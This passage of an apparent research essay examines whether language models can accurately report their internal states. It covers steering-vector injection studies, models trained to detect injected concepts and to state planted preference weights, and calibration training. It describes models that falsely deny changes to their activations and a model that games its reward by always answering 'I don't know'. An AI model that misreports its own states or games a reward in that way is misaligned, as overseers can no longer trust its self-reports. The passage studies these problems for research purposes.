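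The same controls did detect other emotions. In 6 of 20 comparisons for sadness and fear, models attributed the injected emotion to themselves more often than to the passage, by 2 to 30 points.

Ferrara also removed the option of answering "nothing" for the smaller models, asking them, for example, whether an injected pattern was closer to pain or sadness. Removing the option to abstain had revealed answers the models could give to Ling and colleagues' logic problems, but here the vector did not make the models choose pain any more often than the altered text alone did. Letting them describe their state freely, or complete the sentence "Right now I feel", did not help either. If access means answering correctly when forced to choose, these models had no access to the pain state under the questions Ferrara tried.

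Ferrara trained copies of the models to name the states, and the copies did so on every new task, so the question format did not prevent the original models from naming them. The original models' answers also contained clues to their states. At the highest steering strength, an unsteered model that read these answers as someone else's writing identified pain in 15 to 79% of cases.

However, "pain" may not be the best name for the injected state. When Ferrara steered Llama at the usual strength and had it continue text ending in "I feel:", 9 of 10 continuations contained words of self-reproach, such as "guilty", and none mentioned physical pain. The list of options did not include guilt or shame, so a model could have noticed the state but found no suitable name for it. That would not justify the answer "nothing", which the three models without the add-on gave in 78 to 100% of reports at that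 strength, even while the vector was still active.

### Caution or a trained phrase

"I don't have feelings" could be a sensible answer for a model to give. Models learn from so much human writing about emotions that they could describe feelings fluently whether or not they had any. The denial may also be true. Steering a model with a pain vector changes its activations, but nobody knows whether it makes the model feel anything. So a steered model may be right to answer "nothing" when asked how it feels, but it would be wrong to say that its activations have not changed.

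However, a denial is still a claim. The cautious answer would be "I can't tell," but Ferrara's list of options did not include it.

The denial could also be a trained phrase that the model repeats regardless of its state. Two results fit this explanation. Without the add-on, the larger Qwen always reported no change, and Gemma's detections rose when researchers weakened its refusals. But the add-on helped the larger Qwen little more than it had helped the smaller one. Under one wording, the larger Qwen reported a pattern with no emotional character in 71% of trials where nothing had been injected.

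A trained denial can still be appropriate, because developers can train a model to say something true. DeTure argues that teaching a model to misreport one kind of state makes its other self-reports less trustworthy. This worry is reasonable, but the survey did not measure the accuracy of any other self-reports.

Researchers could learn more by testing whether a model's disclaimers are selective. They could ask the model about its feelings and its layers, and also whether it knows a certain fact or would refuse a certain request. A cautious model would decline the first two questions and usually answer the others, while a model repeating a stock phrase might disclaim all four.

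Ferrara's pain study may already contain evidence about how confident models are in their denials. Every reply in the main test had to include a confidence between 0 and 1, but Ferrara scored only whether the model reported a change and which option it chose. The larger Qwen always gave the same verdict without the add-on, so any warning would most likely appear in its confidence. In the masked-introspection test, the smaller Qwen reported less confidence in "no change" when a change had occurred. Ferrara has released the raw results of the pain study, so other researchers could check whether confidence also fell when the model denied an injected pain state.

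## Training models to report on themselves

Some models may give the same denial whatever their state because they have never learned to report what they compute. After training on 800 examples, Ferrara's copy of Qwen2.5-7B made no errors in reporting the changes it was tested on, which suggests that this can happen. Training can therefore improve reports, but it is less clear whether it can also teach a model to doubt the reports it still gets wrong, and whether that doubt would extend to states outside the training data.

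### Detecting injected concepts

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to detect and name injected concepts. They made vectors for 500 concepts, much as Lindsey did, and added them about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The training examples also included trials with no injection and others with a random vector.

The models were then tested on 121 new concepts, including words in 13 languages. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 7.9% of injections before training and 95.5% afterwards, and named the right concept on 71.2% of trials. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected only 43.3% after training. No model raised a false alarm on the standard test's 125 trials without an injection, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%. In a separate test that varied where in the prompt the concept was injected, Gemma 2 9B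 raised false alarms on 4 to 6% of trials.

The researchers scored the models' claims and the names they gave, but not the models' confidence. The concepts were new to the models, but they had been trained on the same kind of change. When the researchers made vectors by other methods and scaled them to the same size, detection depended on how closely a vector's direction matched that of the type used in training. The table gives this match as cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

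| How the researchers made the vector | Similarity to the training type | Detection rate | Chance a no is right (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% | 90% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% | 92% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% | 74% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% | 50% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% | 52% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% | 50% |

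The last column assumes that half the trials include a change and that the model raises no false alarms. If a model learned from the training vectors to be 90% confident when it answers "no", it would be badly overconfident on vectors made from principal components.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa analyse an idealised detector, and their analysis helps explain why confidence might fail along with detection. Suppose that activations h normally vary around an average μ in a bell curve with covariance Σ. The evidence that someone added a vector v at strength α is then

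log-likelihood ratio = α vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) − ½ α² vᵀΣ⁻¹v

If b is the share of trials with an injection, this gives a perfectly calibrated confidence:

P(injected) = σ(log-likelihood ratio + log(b / (1 − b)))

If the experimenter adds a different vector w, for which vᵀΣ⁻¹w = 0, the ratio doesn't change, so the detector answers "no" with the same confidence as if no vector had been added. The trained models are not ideal detectors, but their near-zero detection of some vectors is consistent with this result.

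The training may even have encouraged false denials. On trials with a random vector, the researchers trained the models to give a negative answer, such as "My activation space appears normal." They count this answer as correct because a random vector represents no concept. That is reasonable if the question is about injected thoughts, but the answer is false as a statement about activations.

Learning to detect injections also changed the models' other behaviour. Gemma 2 9B's score on school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Without any steering, Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%. A trained copy's reports may therefore be true of the copy but not of the original model. For example, the copy could accurately predict its own refusals and still mislead a developer who wanted to know when the original would refuse.

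### A single bias vector

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested a much smaller change. It trained one bias vector, a fixed list of numbers that the model adds to its activations for every input. On concepts left out of training, detection rose by 75 percentage points, and the share of trials on which the model both detected and named the concept rose by 55 points. False positives did not rise meaningfully.

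The bias vector is the same on injection and sham trials, so it can't provide the information that distinguishes them. The model must already have been computing that information. This fits the earlier suggestion that Gemma's internal evidence of an injection is fairly good, but its threshold for answering "yes" is too high.

As in the larger training study, the researchers tested the model on concepts left out of training, but not on new kinds of change, and they scored detection and naming, but not confidence. They could use the same vector to check whether the model's confidence could have flagged its errors before training. It could have if the model was already less confident in the denials that the vector turned into detections.

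### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Few users will ask a model about injected vectors, but many may ask why it recommended one flat over another. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made such explanations checkable by planting the preferences themselves. They invented 100 buyers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes such as ceiling height. Each buyer chose whichever of two options had the higher score:

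score = Σᵢ wᵢ × xᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight on attribute i and xᵢ is the option's value for that attribute. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per buyer, without showing them the weights. They then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations to state those weights.

Before any training in how to report, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stated weights that correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models, which had not learned the preferences, stated weights that correlated with the learned ones at only 0.10 and −0.01, so guessing from common sense explains little of the result. The researchers then trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the buyers, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

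This training also helped with 100 new buyers whose preferences the researchers had not planted. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. It is encouraging that the gain carried over from planted preferences to natural ones. But common sense may explain more of the correlation for natural preferences, because a model could assume that Jean Valjean cares about the price of cereal both when it chooses for him and when it describes the choice. The training may also have taught the models to use the numerical scale better.

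Plunkett and colleagues held out buyers and products from training, but they tested only reports of how much weight a model gave each factor in a choice, not reports of other internal processes. They also leave open whether the models introspect at all, since learning the preferences might have taught the models to describe them.

The researchers did not measure confidence either. Even a correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variation in the weights unexplained, and a reader can't tell which of the stated weights are wrong. The data may offer a way to tell, because the researchers asked for each buyer's weights with ten different prompts and averaged the answers. If the weights that varied most between prompts were also the least accurate, that variation would be an easy way to flag doubtful reports.

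### Two signals in trained confidence

Other researchers have trained models' confidence directly, but only their confidence in factual answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers held out whole topics for testing.

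Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the researchers read the trained models' confidence from a probe on the activations instead of asking the models to state it.

They compared this trained confidence with two properties of a model's answers. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency is how strongly the model concentrates its probability on a few options, whether or not they are correct:

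consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

Here M is the number of options and H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when every option is equally likely. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has an accuracy of 0.01 but a consistency of 0.88.

On held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high confidence on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On held-out arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out problems were easy multiplications, and the training set contained harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions.

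Yax and colleagues conclude that the models first learned to predict how consistent their own answers would be, which they could do even on unfamiliar topics. Later in training, they also learned how well they do on familiar kinds of question, much as an outsider could learn from their past results. This later knowledge did not extend far beyond the training topics. When tested on medicine, models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency.

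Output consistency is a real property of the model's state, so this is some evidence that a learned self-assessment can generalize. But consistency would be a poor guide to errors that the model repeats, such as Haiku's claim that it carried the 1. Gemma would also have repeated its denials of the concepts it never detected, so confidence that tracked consistency would have been high there too.

### Training a model to know what it knows

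Park and colleagues trained models on the two-conversation trivia task described earlier. They measured success with type 2 d′, the d′ of a model's claims to know an answer.

Their method makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy on both conversations, and moves the model's weights towards the copies that scored highest. A copy earns one point for a correct answer and one for a claim that matches the outcome. Both points are necessary. When the researchers rewarded only matching claims, a model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question, which made its claims of ignorance true.

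They also compared their method with training aimed at calibration. For Qwen2.5-3B, the results were as follows.

| Version | Calibration error | Type 2 d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.3% | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| After calibration training | 2.1% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| After training by Park and colleagues | not given | 1.02 | 0.75 |

Calibration training removed nearly all the calibration error but barely improved the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Training a model to abstain can have a similar problem. One method greatly improved a smaller Qwen model's score on the method's own measure of abstention, but the model's d′, a measure of discrimination, fell from 0.44 to −0.24. A developer who trained confidence in introspective reports and checked only the calibration error could easily mistake a disclaimer that the model attaches to every report for a warning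 that a particular report is unreliable.

The gains from Park and colleagues' method carried over to other sets of factual questions and, less strongly, to other languages. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method raised d′ on newly taught invented facts from 0.20 to 0.65, although the model had never been trained to say which of those facts it knew.

These results seem to conflict with Yax and colleagues' finding that knowledge of accuracy stays close to the training topics. Output consistency could explain both. A model tends to give the same answer repeatedly when it has learned a fact, including an invented one, so a model that learned to track consistency would improve on all of these tests. Researchers could test this explanation by scoring claims of knowledge only on answers that the model gives equally consistently.

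### The transfer problem

To train a model to judge how reliable its reports about itself are, researchers need reports they can check, such as those about its knowledge of facts, future refusals, planted preferences and injected vectors. What the model learns from these may not carry over to reports that nobody can check, such as its account of why it gave some advice.

A model could become well calibrated on checkable reports by learning features that those reports share. For example, it might learn that half of all trials contain an injection, or that certain questions usually get correct reports. Suppose Qwen2.5-32B detects 95.5% of injections and has a false positive rate of 2.4%, roughly the highest rate consistent with the data. Its "yes" would be right 98% of the time if half the trials contained an injection, but only 29% of the time if one in 100 did. A model that had learned to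 be 98% confident in its "yes" would therefore be overconfident when injections were rare, even if its ability to detect them had not changed.

None of the five training studies rules this out, because none trained a model's confidence on some kinds of introspective report and then tested it on a different kind. The studies did test models on new concepts, vector types, products, topics and languages.

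### A test that holds out whole kinds of state

Researchers could start with four kinds of report: whether the model knows a fact, whether it will refuse a request, how it weighs attributes in a choice, and whether its activations contain an injected concept. They would train the model's confidence in its reports on three kinds and test it on the fourth, repeating this so that each kind is left out once.

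They should collect the reports first and train only the confidence attached to them. Otherwise the model might raise its score by changing what it reports, or by changing the state itself, as the model that learned to answer "I don't know" did. The Brier score would be a suitable penalty. If a report has probability p of being correct and the model gives confidence c, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

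This is lowest when c = p, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

The main result should be the AUROC within the held-out kind of report, because pooling all four kinds would reward a model for learning that, say, predictions of refusal are usually right and reports of injections are usually wrong. Two comparisons would help explain a good result. If another model could rate the reports equally well from the text alone, the confidence ratings would not require privileged access. If repeating the question and counting how often the report changed worked equally well, the model would have learned only to track consistency.

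The test should also include planted states that the model can't detect. Researchers could use vectors like those in the table that almost always escaped detection, after confirming that the model does no better than chance at choosing between "changed" and "unchanged". No confidence score could then separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but if the prompt described the kind of change and said that it occurred on half the trials, the right confidence for either answer would be 50%. A model that had merely learned to trust its denials would instead report something close to the confidence that was right in training.

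A model could pass this part by reporting 50% confidence on everything unfamiliar. To rule that out, researchers would need to mix in another new kind of change that the model can detect, described in equally unfamiliar terms. The model's confidence should stay high for this kind and fall for the kind it can't detect.

### Whether to expect transfer

The best reason to expect some transfer is that models seem to compute useful information before anyone trains them to report it. Otherwise, a single fixed vector could not have improved detection so much. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also found that their training mostly redirected a computation the original model already performed. If many kinds of state leave similar signs of uncertainty in the activations, a model that learned to read those signs for facts and refusals might also read them for other states.

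Consistency tracking spreads across topics, which gives this idea some support. It would be most useful for reports that a model makes up afresh each time, since a model that gives three different reasons for the same choice can't be right about all of them.

The evidence against broad transfer is stronger. The detectors trained on one type of vector missed others of the same size, and a model whose confidence relied on the same evidence would probably miss them too. Lindsey's experiments suggest that different introspective reports depend on separate mechanisms, and in Ackerman's games the models that could tell whether they knew an answer were not the ones that could tell what they would have answered. Unreliable reports may share no sign that a model could be trained to detect.

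Even if there is a sign that a report is unreliable, it would have to mark false reports that are stable and plausible as well as those that vary. Training could include stable, plausible examples, such as a model's repeated denials of changes that researchers planted in it and explanations of its arithmetic method that circuit tracing has shown to be false. Tracing is slow, so there would be few arithmetic examples, but testing on a held-out set of them would show whether a model trained on other reports had learned to doubt its claim that it carried the 1 when adding.
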